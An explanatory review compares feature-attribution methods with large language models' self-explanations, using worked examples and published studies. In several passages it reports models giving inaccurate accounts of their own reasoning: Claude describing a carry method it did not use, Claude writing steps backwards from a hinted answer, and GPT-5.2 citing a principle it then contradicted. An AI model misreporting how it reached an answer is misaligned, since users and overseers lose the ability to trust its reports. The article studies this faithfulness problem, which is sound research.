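# Feature attributions and self-explanations in large language models: which better reflects how the model decides

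## Two ways to explain a language model's answer

Feature attribution and self-explanation are two ways to explain why a large language model gave a particular answer. A feature attribution scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. An analyst computes these scores by running a procedure on the model from outside. A self-explanation is text the model writes, when prompted, to explain its own answer. The two methods can identify different words as important for the same answer, and it is then an open question which, if either, is closer to how the model decided.

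People act on such explanations. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives the examples of a clinician checking whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence and a developer tracing an error to a misleading cue in the data. It also discusses American lenders, who must by law send refused applicants the principal reasons for the refusal. An explanation that names the wrong reasons misleads all of these people, and is more dangerous if it sounds right.

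### How a language model classifies

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces a special stop token. Chatbots work the same way. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues, 2023) describes how the software joins all earlier messages into one text, notes who wrote each, and has the model continue it. The model therefore generates an answer and an explanation of that answer by the same process.

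A classifier assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. To use a language model as a classifier, a researcher writes a prompt that contains the input, lists the labels and asks the model to reply with only one of them. The next word is the model's answer, and the probabilities of the competing labels show how strongly the model favours it. An attribution method needs a number of this kind because it measures how much each input feature contributes to that number. When a company does not release the probabilities, researchers need a substitute. Huang's group, working with ChatGPT in 2023, had the model write down its confidence as a decimal between 0 and 1.

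### One pair of sentences

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, which holds 570,152 pairs of sentences. The first sentence of a pair, the premise, is usually a photograph's caption. Workers who saw only the caption wrote three new ones for the same photograph: one definitely true (labeled entailment), one possibly true (neutral) and one definitely false (contradiction). For *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) paid other workers to justify the labels. These workers saw each pair and its label, highlighted the words they considered essential, and wrote a sentence of explanation. For a contradiction, they had to highlight at least one word in each sentence.

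The example throughout is a pair of sentences from e-SNLI. The premise is "Five children playing soccer chase after a ball", the second sentence (the hypothesis) is "There are ten children playing", and the label is contradiction. The label holds only because both sentences must describe the same photograph. Otherwise both could be true, since five of the ten children playing could be chasing a ball.

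A rationale is a set of input words offered as the basis of an answer. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) gives the human rationale for this pair as [Five, ten].

An attribution method starts from the label word in the output and scores each token in the prompt. For the soccer pair, the scores might be ten 0.40, Five 0.25, children 0.12, playing 0.06 and soccer 0.03, with lower scores for the remaining tokens (these numbers are invented). In the notation of Shanklin and colleagues, an attribution for an input with *d* features is a vector φ of *d* real numbers, while a rationale *R* is a subset of {1, …, *d*}, without scores. The usual way to turn an attribution into a rationale is to keep the *k* features with the highest scores. With *k* = 2, the invented scores give [ten, Five].

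Real scores are often less tidy, because the method also scores the instructions and formatting around the two sentences. In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) found that the highest scores often fell on structural tokens, such as the marker that opens the text, rather than on the evidence.

Fayyaz and colleagues prompted each model for a rationale by showing it the sentence pair and the label and asking for the words most relevant to understanding the relationship between the sentences. GPT-4 Turbo returned [children, ten], Mistral-7B returned [Five children, ten children] and Llama-3-8B returned [children, playing]. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B are small.

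The Llama-3 list may be a fair account of how the model decided, even though it looks wrong because it leaves out both numbers. The model may never have compared them, since before any further training Llama-3-8B labelled only 38% of the test pairs correctly, not much better than guessing among three labels. The request is also about the two sentences and their label, so a person who had never seen the model could answer it just as well.

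### Forms of self-explanation

A self-explanation can take forms other than a list of words. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the word list in the table; the other entries are made up to show the form.

| Form | For the soccer pair | Comparison with an attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | children, ten | Direct |
| Scored word list | ten 0.9, Five 0.9, children 0.2, playing 0.0 | Direct, including the ranking |
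| Redacted text | "[REDACTED] children playing soccer…", "There are [REDACTED] children playing" | Direct, once the blanked words are put in a list |
| Counterfactual edit | "There are five children playing" | Partial: the replacement word has no counterpart |
| Free text after the answer | "There cannot be both five and ten children." | Only after translation |
| Reasoning before the answer | "The premise has five children, the hypothesis ten. These conflict, so: contradiction." | Only after translation |

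Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, tested word lists, redactions and counterfactual edits. For a word list, they prompt the model for the words without which nobody could determine the label, a stricter criterion than relevance. For a redaction, the model copies out the text and blanks the important words. A counterfactual is an altered input used to test whether and how the model's answer changes, and here the model writes it. In their example, Llama2-70B rejects a job applicant with a biology degree. When asked for a minimal edit that would reverse the decision, it changes the degree to computer science.

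Huang and colleagues had ChatGPT rate every word and punctuation mark of a film review between −1 and 1. The resulting scored word list has the same format as a feature attribution, but the model generated the scores as text, like any other output.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) distinguishes free-text explanations written after the answer from chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it. Because the model produces each token from the tokens already there, only text written before the answer can influence it. Even then, the reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes cases in which Claude, given a hint about the answer to a hard problem, worked backwards and produced intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted answer.

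Comparing free text with attributions requires translating one into the other. Hong and Roth put the attributions into words, using fixed templates such as "The most important tokens for the model's prediction are…". They then compared the two kinds of explanation by their simulatability, which is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to other inputs.

Most studies avoid the translation by asking for word lists. Brandl and Eberle give three reasons: the words come from the input, human annotations exist in the same format, and researchers have spent years developing tests for such explanations, while tests for free text are still being developed. They acknowledge that word lists sacrifice some realism, since free text is closer to what users get.

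A list of words also omits how they are related. [Five, ten], for example, identifies two words but not what is wrong with them. When Camburu and colleagues built e-SNLI, they checked that each written explanation also used words the annotator had not highlighted, because a correct explanation has to state the link between the keywords.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects the process that produced the model's answer, and plausible to the degree that it convinces people or matches their own reasons. The distinction predates Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), but most later work starts from their account. They criticized researchers for conflating the two properties and thought that a plausible but unfaithful explanation might be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction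 that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

Anthropic researchers found a clear example of such an explanation when they traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. Several paths worked in parallel. One roughly estimated the sum, another determined the last digit exactly, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of adding the units and carrying the 1. This explanation is plausible, but it does not describe the computation the researchers found.

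Camburu and colleagues illustrate the opposite case with a classifier, presented by Ribeiro and colleagues, that distinguished texts about Christianity from texts about atheism with 94% accuracy. It relied largely on words in the message headers, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". An explanation that listed these three words would be faithful, but most readers would take it for a malfunction because a word like "Host" has no obvious connection to atheism.

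The corpus behind e-SNLI has the same problem. Words like "nobody" and "sleeping" occur mostly in contradictions, and a network given only the hypothesis, without the premise, still predicted the right label 67% of the time. If a model answered the soccer pair that way, "Five" would not belong in a faithful rationale, even though a human annotator would expect it there.

In *From Plausible to Actionable* (July 2026), Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues summed up self-explanations as highly plausible but questionably faithful. They attribute the plausibility partly to developers optimising these models to write coherent and helpful text.

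### Why every test is indirect

There is no available record of a model's real reasons against which to check each explanation. An open model's weights and activations can be inspected, but they are billions of numbers, and nobody can simply read a decision from them. Human judgement can't replace such a record. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Human rationales can't replace it either, because they record why people think the label is correct; the e-SNLI annotators, for example, never saw a model.

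So researchers derive some consequence from the explanation and check whether it holds. A deletion test, for example, removes the words that an explanation names and measures how the model's output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions underneath the tests of their day:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process.
- On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar.
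- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent.

They did not endorse all of these, and the soccer pair gives a reason to hesitate over the last. Removing "ten" leaves the hypothesis that children are playing, so the right label is entailment. If "Five" is removed instead, the number of children is unknown and the right label is neutral. The pair is a contradiction only when both numbers are present, so "ten" has no separate contribution to measure.

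Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that all three assumptions do not hold for large language models. The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, a missing comma can change a prediction, and a model may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training. These are good reasons not to trust any single test, but testing can still be useful, particularly if one accepts Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation must leave something out because it is shorter than the process it explains.

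The tests also give conflicting results. Shanklin and colleagues proved that, for any two of three accepted measures of faithfulness, there are cases in which they rank the same two explanations in opposite order. They think this happens mainly because the requirement that an explanation reflect the model's behaviour doesn't specify which behaviour, so each measure uses a different one, rather than because the measures are faulty.

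### Three meanings of "decision process"

Much of the disagreement becomes easier to follow once one separates three things that "decision process" can mean.

Explaining a language model's answer can mean identifying which inputs mattered. One changes the input and observes the output, without needing to know what happens in between. This category includes attributions, word lists and deletion tests.

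"How the model decides" can also mean the internal computation that ran. Studying that requires looking inside the model and preferably altering something there. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) explicitly distinguishes interventions on the input, such as masking a token, from interventions on the model's internal variables. *NeuroFaith* (2025) scores a self-explanation by the proportion of its concepts that prove important to the model's internal processing.

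Lastly, it can mean the rule that governs the model's behaviour across inputs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) takes this view, requiring a faithful explanation to help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. In one example of an unfaithful explanation, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a runaway vehicle should stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. The model stayed on course and explained that, because the numbers were equal, it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men, contradicting that principle.

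An explanation can reflect how a model decides in one sense but not in another. Claude's explanation that it carried the 1 is false as a description of its internal computation. But the explanation refers to the digits of both numbers, which do affect the answer, and someone who believed it would correctly predict Claude's answers to other sums as long as Claude added correctly.

For the soccer pair, [Five, ten] is a claim about which inputs mattered, and we can test it by masking the two words. "The numbers differ" also implies a rule, under which the answer should become entailment if we change "ten" to "five" or change both numbers to seven. Even if a model passed these checks, we still might not know how it compares five with ten inside the network.

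## How attribution methods score the words of a prompt

An attribution method divides one number, *f*(*x*), among the words of the prompt *x*. For a classifier, this number is usually the label's probability or its logit, the raw score from which the model computes the probability. For occlusion, Shapley values and LIME, the analyst alters the prompt and reruns the model, so these methods need only the model's outputs. Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and attention weights come from inside the network, so the analyst needs access to the model's weights.

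A two-word film review, "not good", is enough to show how the methods differ. Suppose that a model gives the label "positive" these invented probabilities:

| Words in the prompt | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| none | 0.5 |
| "not" | 0.4 |
| "good" | 0.9 |
| "not good" | 0.1 |

### Removing words

Occlusion removes one word at a time and records the effect on the output:

φᵢ = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without word *i*)

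Removing "not" raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9, so "not" scores 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. Removing "good" raises it from 0.1 to 0.4, so "good" scores −0.3. Bastings and Filippova explain in *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) that a prompt of *n* words takes *n* + 1 runs of the model. To remove a word, the analyst can delete it from the prompt or, with access to the weights, set its embedding (the list of numbers that represents it inside the model) to zero.

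"Good" counts against the positive label because occlusion measures the effect of removing that word alone, and removing "good" while keeping "not" makes the review more positive. The scores do not add up to the words' combined effect. They total −1.1, while the two words together lower the probability by only 0.4, from 0.5 to 0.1. The totals differ because occlusion counts the interaction between the words twice, once for each word.

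Shapley values count it once. They come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together, and Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed them as a common standard for feature attribution under the name SHAP. The analyst starts from an empty prompt, adds the words one by one, notes how much each addition changes the output, and averages over every order of adding them. (The words keep their places in the text; only the moment at which each appears varies.) "Not good" has two orders:

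- "not" first: "not" changes the probability by 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, then "good" changes it by 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3.
- "good" first: "good" changes it by 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4, then "not" changes it by 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8.

The averages are −0.45 for "not" and +0.05 for "good". In general,

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *f*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *f*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of words that leaves out word *i*, and *f*(*S*) is the output when only the words in *S* are present. The factorial fraction is the share of orderings of the words in which exactly the words in *S* come before *i*.

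The starting value and the scores add up to the model's actual output: 0.5 − 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.1. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They also want a missing feature to score zero and the scores to be consistent, meaning that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, its score should not fall. They proved that among attributions that explain an output as a starting value plus one score per feature, only Shapley values have all three properties.

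Calculating the values exactly requires running the model on every subset of the words, and *n* words have 2ⁿ subsets. Twenty words already require more than a million runs, so in practice analysts estimate the values from a sample of subsets.

It is also unclear what it means for a word to be absent. To score "good" without "not", one could fill the gap with random words from other reviews or with words that often precede "good", such as "very". Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two procedures give the same Shapley values only if the features are independent, which words in a sentence hardly ever are.

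LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, approximates the model near the prompt with a linear formula. The analyst makes many copies of the prompt with random words removed, runs the model on all of them, and gives more weight to the copies closest to the original. A regression then finds the word scores *w* that minimise

Σ π(*z*) × [ *w*₀ + *w* · *z* − *f*(*z*) ]² + λ*R*(*w*)

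where *z* marks each word as present (1) or absent (0), π(*z*) is the weight of that copy, and λ*R*(*w*) is a penalty that keeps the formula simple.

LIME's scores depend heavily on the choice of weights. Without the penalty, and with all four versions of "not good" weighted equally, LIME gives "not" −0.45 and "good" +0.05. These equal the Shapley values, though the two methods can differ when there are more than two words. If each missing word halves a version's weight, the scores become −0.57 and −0.07, so the score for "good" changes sign. The more the weights favour versions with few deletions, the closer the scores come to those of occlusion.

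Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's users pick these weights by rule of thumb. With equal weights, for instance, the fitted formula predicts 0.275 for the full review, but the model outputs 0.1. Lundberg and Lee derived the weights that make the regression return Shapley values, and the resulting method is called Kernel SHAP. Its weights are infinite for the empty prompt and the full prompt, which forces the formula to match the model exactly on both.

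### Looking inside the network

An analyst who has the weights can compute the gradient of *f* with respect to each word's embedding **x**ᵢ, written ∇ᵢ*f*(*x*). It measures how fast the output would change if the embedding moved slightly in any direction. Three methods build on it:

- Gradient saliency: φᵢ = ‖∇ᵢ*f*(*x*)‖, the length of the gradient.
- Input×Gradient: φᵢ = ∇ᵢ*f*(*x*) · **x**ᵢ, the gradient multiplied by the embedding itself.
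- Integrated gradients: φᵢ = (**x**ᵢ − **b**ᵢ) · (1/*m*) Σₖ ∇ᵢ*f*(**b** + (*k*/*m*)(**x** − **b**)), with *k* running from 1 to *m*.

Saliency is never negative, so it shows that a word matters but not whether the word raises or lowers the output. Bastings and Filippova note that it measures only how sensitive the output is to changes at that position. Input×Gradient estimates how much the actual word contributed by multiplying the gradient by the word's embedding. Both methods take one forward and one backward pass through the network, however long the prompt is.

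Gradients can be close to zero when the model's prediction is already certain, even for a word that made it certain. To address this, integrated gradients moves from a baseline **b**, such as embeddings of all zeros, to the real prompt in *m* small steps and averages the gradients along the way. This requires *m* forward and backward passes. With enough steps, and if the function is smooth, the scores sum to *f*(*x*) − *f*(**b**), a property called completeness.

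The four probabilities for "not good" do not determine any gradients, since those depend on what the model does between having a word and not having it. Assume the simplest case, in which *a* and *b* run from 0 (absent) to 1 (present) for "not" and "good", and

*f* = 0.5 − 0.1*a* + 0.4*b* − 0.7*ab*

This formula reproduces all four probabilities. At the full review, where *a* and *b* are both 1, its slopes are −0.8 and −0.3, which are the occlusion scores. Averaged along the straight line from the empty prompt to the full one, the slopes are −0.45 and +0.05, which are the Shapley values. The example shows the main division between the methods. Occlusion and Input×Gradient describe the model close to the full prompt, while Shapley values and integrated gradients cover the whole range from an empty prompt to the full one. Real networks are less simple than this formula, so the two methods in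 each pair will usually give different numbers.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts at the output and works backwards. The output value is the total relevance, and each layer passes its relevance down to the layer below until it reaches the input words. In the simplest version of the rule, neuron *i* receives from neuron *j* above it

*R*ᵢ←ⱼ = *R*ⱼ × *a*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *a*ₖ*w*ₖⱼ

where *a*ᵢ is the activation of neuron *i* and *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to *j*. If two neurons contribute 3 and 1 to a neuron above them, they receive three quarters and one quarter of its relevance. This takes one forward pass and one backward pass, but each type of layer needs its own rule, and someone has to program it. Brandl and Eberle used LRP and Input×Gradient, in versions adapted to transformers (the type of network behind most large language models), on Gemma3-12B, Llama3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B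 and Mistral-7B.

| Method | Access | Cost for *n* words | "not" | "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Outputs | *n* + 1 runs | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Shapley values | Outputs | 2ⁿ runs, fewer with sampling | −0.45 | +0.05 |
| LIME, weight halved per missing word | Outputs | Thousands of runs by default | −0.57 | −0.07 |
| Gradient saliency | Weights | One forward and one backward pass | 0.8 | 0.3 |
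| Input×Gradient | Weights | One forward and one backward pass | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Integrated gradients | Weights | *m* forward and backward passes | −0.45 | +0.05 |
| LRP | Weights, and a rule for each layer type | One forward and one special backward pass | Depends on the network | Depends on the network |
| Attention weights | Internal values | One forward pass | Depends on the network | Depends on the network |

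### The dispute over attention

Attention weights are the cheapest scores of all, because a transformer computes them anyway. It builds a representation of each token by mixing in information from other tokens, and the weights set the proportions:

αᵢ = exp(*e*ᵢ) / Σₖ exp(*e*ₖ)

Here *e*ᵢ measures how relevant token *i* is to the position the model is working on. The weights sum to 1 and are all positive, so they cannot show that "not" makes a positive label less likely. A large model also has many sets of weights in each of its many layers, and the analyst has to choose among them or average them.

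Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights agree with other measures of a word's importance and whether changing the weights would change the prediction. They worked mainly with LSTMs, an older type of network, with a single attention layer. The rank correlation between attention and gradients, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings, averaged about 0.4 on the Stanford inference corpus and about 0.1 on a task of telling hockey posts from baseball posts. In one negative film review, attention was focused on the word "waste". Jain and Wallace found other weights that shifted the focus to "was" and left the prediction unchanged.

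In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the weak correlations but rejected the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had substituted those weights by hand, separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention may provide one explanation among several, so finding another does not refute it.

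Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the weights carry information. They trained a simple network that read each word in isolation to identify diabetes patients from hospital discharge summaries. Its F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) was 0.404 when all words counted equally and 0.753 when it used an LSTM's attention weights. When classifying news by topic, however, an LSTM did almost as well with equal weights as with its own, so attention could hardly explain its predictions.

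Bastings and Filippova argued that if a developer wants to know which input words mattered, other methods measure that directly, from the input embeddings to the output. Attention weights describe a single point in the computation, where each representation may already contain information from neighbouring words. This argument seems right to me only if the question is which words mattered, and they acknowledge that the role of attention is worth studying for other reasons.

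The experiments on both sides of the debate used LSTMs with one attention layer. Mixed representations are a greater problem in a transformer, where dozens of layers mix them repeatedly. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, describes the debate as unlikely to end soon. Researchers still compute attention scores for large models, usually alongside gradient scores, as Fayyaz and colleagues did for Llama and Mistral.

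### From one label to a long answer

A label is often a single token, but an answer may run to hundreds, and the analyst has to turn all of them into one number. If the model's probabilities are available, the usual choice is the average log probability of the original answer:

*S*(*x*) = (1/ℓ) Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

where *y*₁ to *y*ₗ are the ℓ tokens of the answer. The analyst alters the prompt, keeps the answer as it was, and measures how much less probable it has become. If the model returns only text, the analyst has it answer each altered prompt afresh and measures how similar the new answer is to the original.

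*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) presents MExGen, a framework that combines both options with occlusion and with variants of LIME and Shapley values that need less computation. The paper tests it on summaries and answers from three models of 306 million to 20 billion parameters. Log probabilities gave the most dependable scores. When these were unavailable, BERTScore, which uses a small language model to compare two texts, was the best substitute. But the 88 machine-learning practitioners in the user study thought the BERTScore explanations reflected the model better, a judgment that measures plausibility. The paper's 2025 version also reports that MExGen's explanations were more faithful than the models' self-explanations.

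Answers longer than one token create a further difficulty, because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". "Le chien est" helps to predict "noir", but the meaning of "noir" comes from "black". Either can score higher, depending on which tokens the analyst chooses to score.

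Nguyen used integrated gradients to score tokens in OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model, on 120 short factual questions. Tokens the model had already generated received 29% of the attribution, the question received 25%, and formatting tokens received most of the rest. When Nguyen held the generated tokens fixed and scored only the prompt, nearly half of the five top-ranked prompt tokens changed. The original scores do not establish that the question hardly mattered.

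Holding the generated tokens fixed has a drawback too, because it leaves out any influence the prompt had through those tokens. This matters most when a model reasons at length before it answers. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, address this with a graph that links each generated step to the prompt and to all earlier steps. The weights leading into a step sum to 1. A prompt sentence's total influence is calculated by multiplying the weights along each path from it to the answer, then adding the results. Suppose a sentence has a direct weight of 0.1 on the answer and 0.5 on a reasoning step, which has a weight of 0.6 on the answer. The sentence's total influence is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4, four times its direct weight. Walker and Ewetz report average gains in faithfulness of up to 40% over methods that ignore these paths.

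Most of this recent work still uses small open models. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), for example, covers eight models with 137 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Users cannot compute gradients or LRP scores for a model available only as a service. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) tries to work within that limit. The user picks sentences from the answer, and a separate interpreter identifies the prompt sentences that influenced them most.

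### Words or sentences

The choice of unit affects both the number of model runs and the result. For a document of 1,000 words in 50 sentences, occlusion takes 1,001 runs to score every word and 51 to score every sentence. MExGen compromises by scoring the sentences, splitting only the most important ones into phrases or words, and scoring again. Splitting two 20-word sentences into words leaves 88 units, so the two rounds take 140 runs in total.

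Single words can also be too small to carry the relevant meaning. *CafGa* (2025), a tool that lets users group words themselves, gives the example of a journey whose view "made it worth it", a phrase that is positive in a way that none of its four words is alone.

When "not good" is treated as a single unit, occlusion and Shapley values both give it a score of 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. The methods now agree because the interaction between the two words, which they divided differently when scoring each word separately, lies inside the unit. But the score no longer shows that "not" was responsible for the low probability.

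### Why the methods disagree

Sarpong and Commey trace most disagreements between attribution methods to choices that users rarely see: what counts as the absence of a feature, which baseline to use, which path to follow from the baseline to the input, which altered inputs to sample, and what quantity to pass back through the network. They conclude that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two methods is correct, and that researchers should report these choices along with the scores.

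The choice of *f* can change how a method ranks the words of a prompt. Nguyen scored the same tokens with the same method three times, using the logit, the probability and the log probability as *f*. Probability and log probability always put candidate tokens in the same order, but the two rankings of prompt words they produced had a correlation of only 0.47.

Disagreement between methods can also mean that a score is wrong, even as a measure of what its method is meant to capture. A prompt with missing words may be unlike anything in the training data, and Bastings and Filippova note that the output may then change because the text is strange rather than because the missing word was important. Integrated gradients has a similar weakness, since the points between the baseline and the prompt don't correspond to real words.

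### The impossibility theorems

Completeness is attractive because it leaves no part of the output unexplained. But Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that it does not protect against a serious kind of error. They imagine a user who wants to know how changing one feature would affect the output, for example whether a higher income would make a loan more likely. The user must choose between two possibilities, such as "rises" and "falls", using only the attribution scores.

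The main theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions. For any such method, and any way of reading its scores,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

In the loan example, specificity is the probability of correctly concluding "rises", and sensitivity is the probability of correctly concluding "falls". Each is calculated for the model that makes it lowest. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which reaches the limit.

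The proof constructs two models that behave in opposite ways near the input but receive the same scores. A complete method's scores must add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on the baseline. Far from the input, each model's output can rise or fall by whatever amount makes these totals match, so the total doesn't show how the output changes near the input. The phrase "not good" shows a mild form of the problem, because the Shapley value of "good" is positive even though deleting the word makes the review more positive.

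The theorem has several assumptions:

- The feature varies continuously around its current value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside that neighbourhood.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include functions made of straight pieces, as neural networks are.
- The user knows nothing else about the model that would narrow down the possibilities.

Bilodeau and colleagues expect the result to extend to discrete features with more than a few values. A word treated as either present or absent has only two values, so the theorem applies more naturally to integrated gradients on embeddings than to SHAP on deleted words. Their experiments used tables and images rather than text. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all of them. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did much better on the images.

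Integrated gradients may not be complete in practice. Nguyen tested the method on OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. The choice of sub-networks can change abruptly along the path from the baseline to the prompt. With 200 steps, the scores typically missed the true total by 47%. The theorem does not cover incomplete methods, but their scores may be unreliable too. The rankings were still useful. When Nguyen deleted tokens in order of their scores, the rankings beat random ones for 91% of the outputs.

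*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when equally good models can rely on correlated features to different degrees, no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. This matters most to someone who retrains a model and expects the same explanation afterwards.

The negative results of Bilodeau and colleagues still leave several reliable ways to learn how a model behaves. If the model is linear, most attribution methods describe it correctly. The gradient reliably detects whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change. A user who can query the model can test its behaviour directly instead of inferring it from scores. In one of their examples, about 20,000 queries are enough to detect, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, whether a model responds to small changes in ten features.

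Testing a single word takes much less computation. To find out whether the model would still reject the review without "not", an analyst deletes the word and runs the model once. A prompt of ordinary length has too many combinations of words to check them all, so the analyst still has to choose which deletions to try.

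## What happens when a model is asked to explain its own answer

When a user asks a language model why it gave an answer, the model generates the explanation the same way it generates any other reply. It can't draw on a log of how it produced the answer, because the software doesn't keep one. The explanation depends on the original question, the wording of the request and usually the answer.

### Before the answer or after it

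Let *x* be the question, *y* the answer and *e* the explanation, and let *M*( · | … ) be the model's probabilities for the next piece of text, given everything after the bar. The sign ~ means "drawn from". The model can then work in either order:

- Answer first: *y* ~ *M*( · | *x*), then *e* ~ *M*( · | *x*, *y*)
- Explanation first: *e* ~ *M*( · | *x*), then *y* ~ *M*( · | *x*, *e*)

An explanation written after the answer cannot influence that answer, which the model takes as given. Suppose a user typed "entailment" into the conversation as the model's answer to the soccer pair, then asked for the reasons. The model would continue from a text that shows "entailment" as its own answer, and it might well justify a label it would never have chosen.

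An explanation written before the answer can influence it, but the question is still in the input, so the model may answer from the question without using the explanation. Huang and colleagues give an example in which ChatGPT scored every word of a review before labelling it. The reviewer called it "never a good sign" when a film's star spends the entire film in a coma. ChatGPT gave "good" +0.8, "sign" +0.6, "never" −0.5 and "coma" −0.7. The scores for the whole sentence add up to +2.3, but ChatGPT then labelled the review negative, as most readers would, so it did not base the label on the sum of the scores.

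In either order, the explanation has some connection to the computation behind the answer. Each new token in a transformer draws on the intermediate representations of earlier tokens, including those from which the model produced its answer. It is unclear whether the model uses these representations to describe its own computation or only to produce a likely continuation of the text.

### Asking for an explanation changes the model

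A model's output depends on its weights and on its prompt. Huang and colleagues concluded that changing the prompt in effect gives a different model, so a request for an explanation can change the very thing it asks about. They had ChatGPT classify 100 sentences from film reviews under several prompts:

| What the prompt asked for | Accuracy | Distinct word scores per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 92% | – |
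| Label, then a score for every word | 88% | 5.69 |
| A score for every word, then label | 85% | 2.72 |
| Label, then the most important words | 83% | – |
| The most important words, then label | 80% | – |

The gap between 92% and 88% is only four sentences out of 100 and could be chance, but accuracy was lower under all four prompts that asked for an explanation. It fell even when the label came first, because the instruction to explain was already in the prompt when ChatGPT chose the label and could still affect the choice. A user can avoid this by asking for the explanation in a later message, as Madsen and colleagues did with the rejected job applicant.

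The caveat also affects how to compare the two kinds of explanation. To find the occlusion score of "like" in "I really like this movie", Huang's group ran ChatGPT on "I really this movie" and discarded the scores it wrote for the remaining words. They kept the full prompt because with a shorter one they would have been explaining a different model. They could not do the same for the lists of important words, because ChatGPT writes such a list only if the prompt asks for one, so they treated these lists as if an outside explainer had written them.

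### The argument from access

Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt self-explanations partly because a model has no access to the process that generates its outputs. Spelled out as a comparison with attributions, the argument runs:

1. An attribution method computes its scores from the process that gave the answer.
2. A self-explanation is a new output from a model that developers trained to sound helpful.
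3. Scores computed from a process reflect it better than a text written without access to it.
4. Attributions are therefore more faithful than self-explanations.

Gradients and relevance scores are computed from the run that produced the answer, but occlusion, Shapley values and LIME rerun the model on altered prompts, so they measure how it responds to texts the user never sent. These three methods also depend on the output number whose change they measure. Huang's group had only the confidence that ChatGPT wrote down, which was usually a round figure and often stayed the same when a word was removed. Occlusion gave a score of exactly zero to 54.5% of the words when ChatGPT wrote the label first, and to 82.6% when it wrote the scores first.

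Access to a model's internals does not guarantee a correct summary of them. The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies even to methods that can read every weight in the network. Anthropic's tracing of computations inside Claude goes much further into the model than any attribution method, but Anthropic warns that it captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that some of the mechanisms it finds may be artefacts of the tools. People needed several hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words.

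The claim that self-explanations imitate human ones has better support. Claude described carrying the 1 when asked how it had added 36 and 59, but it had used a different method. Anthropic suggests that during training Claude learned to explain arithmetic by simulating explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without such a guide, and so developed its own methods.

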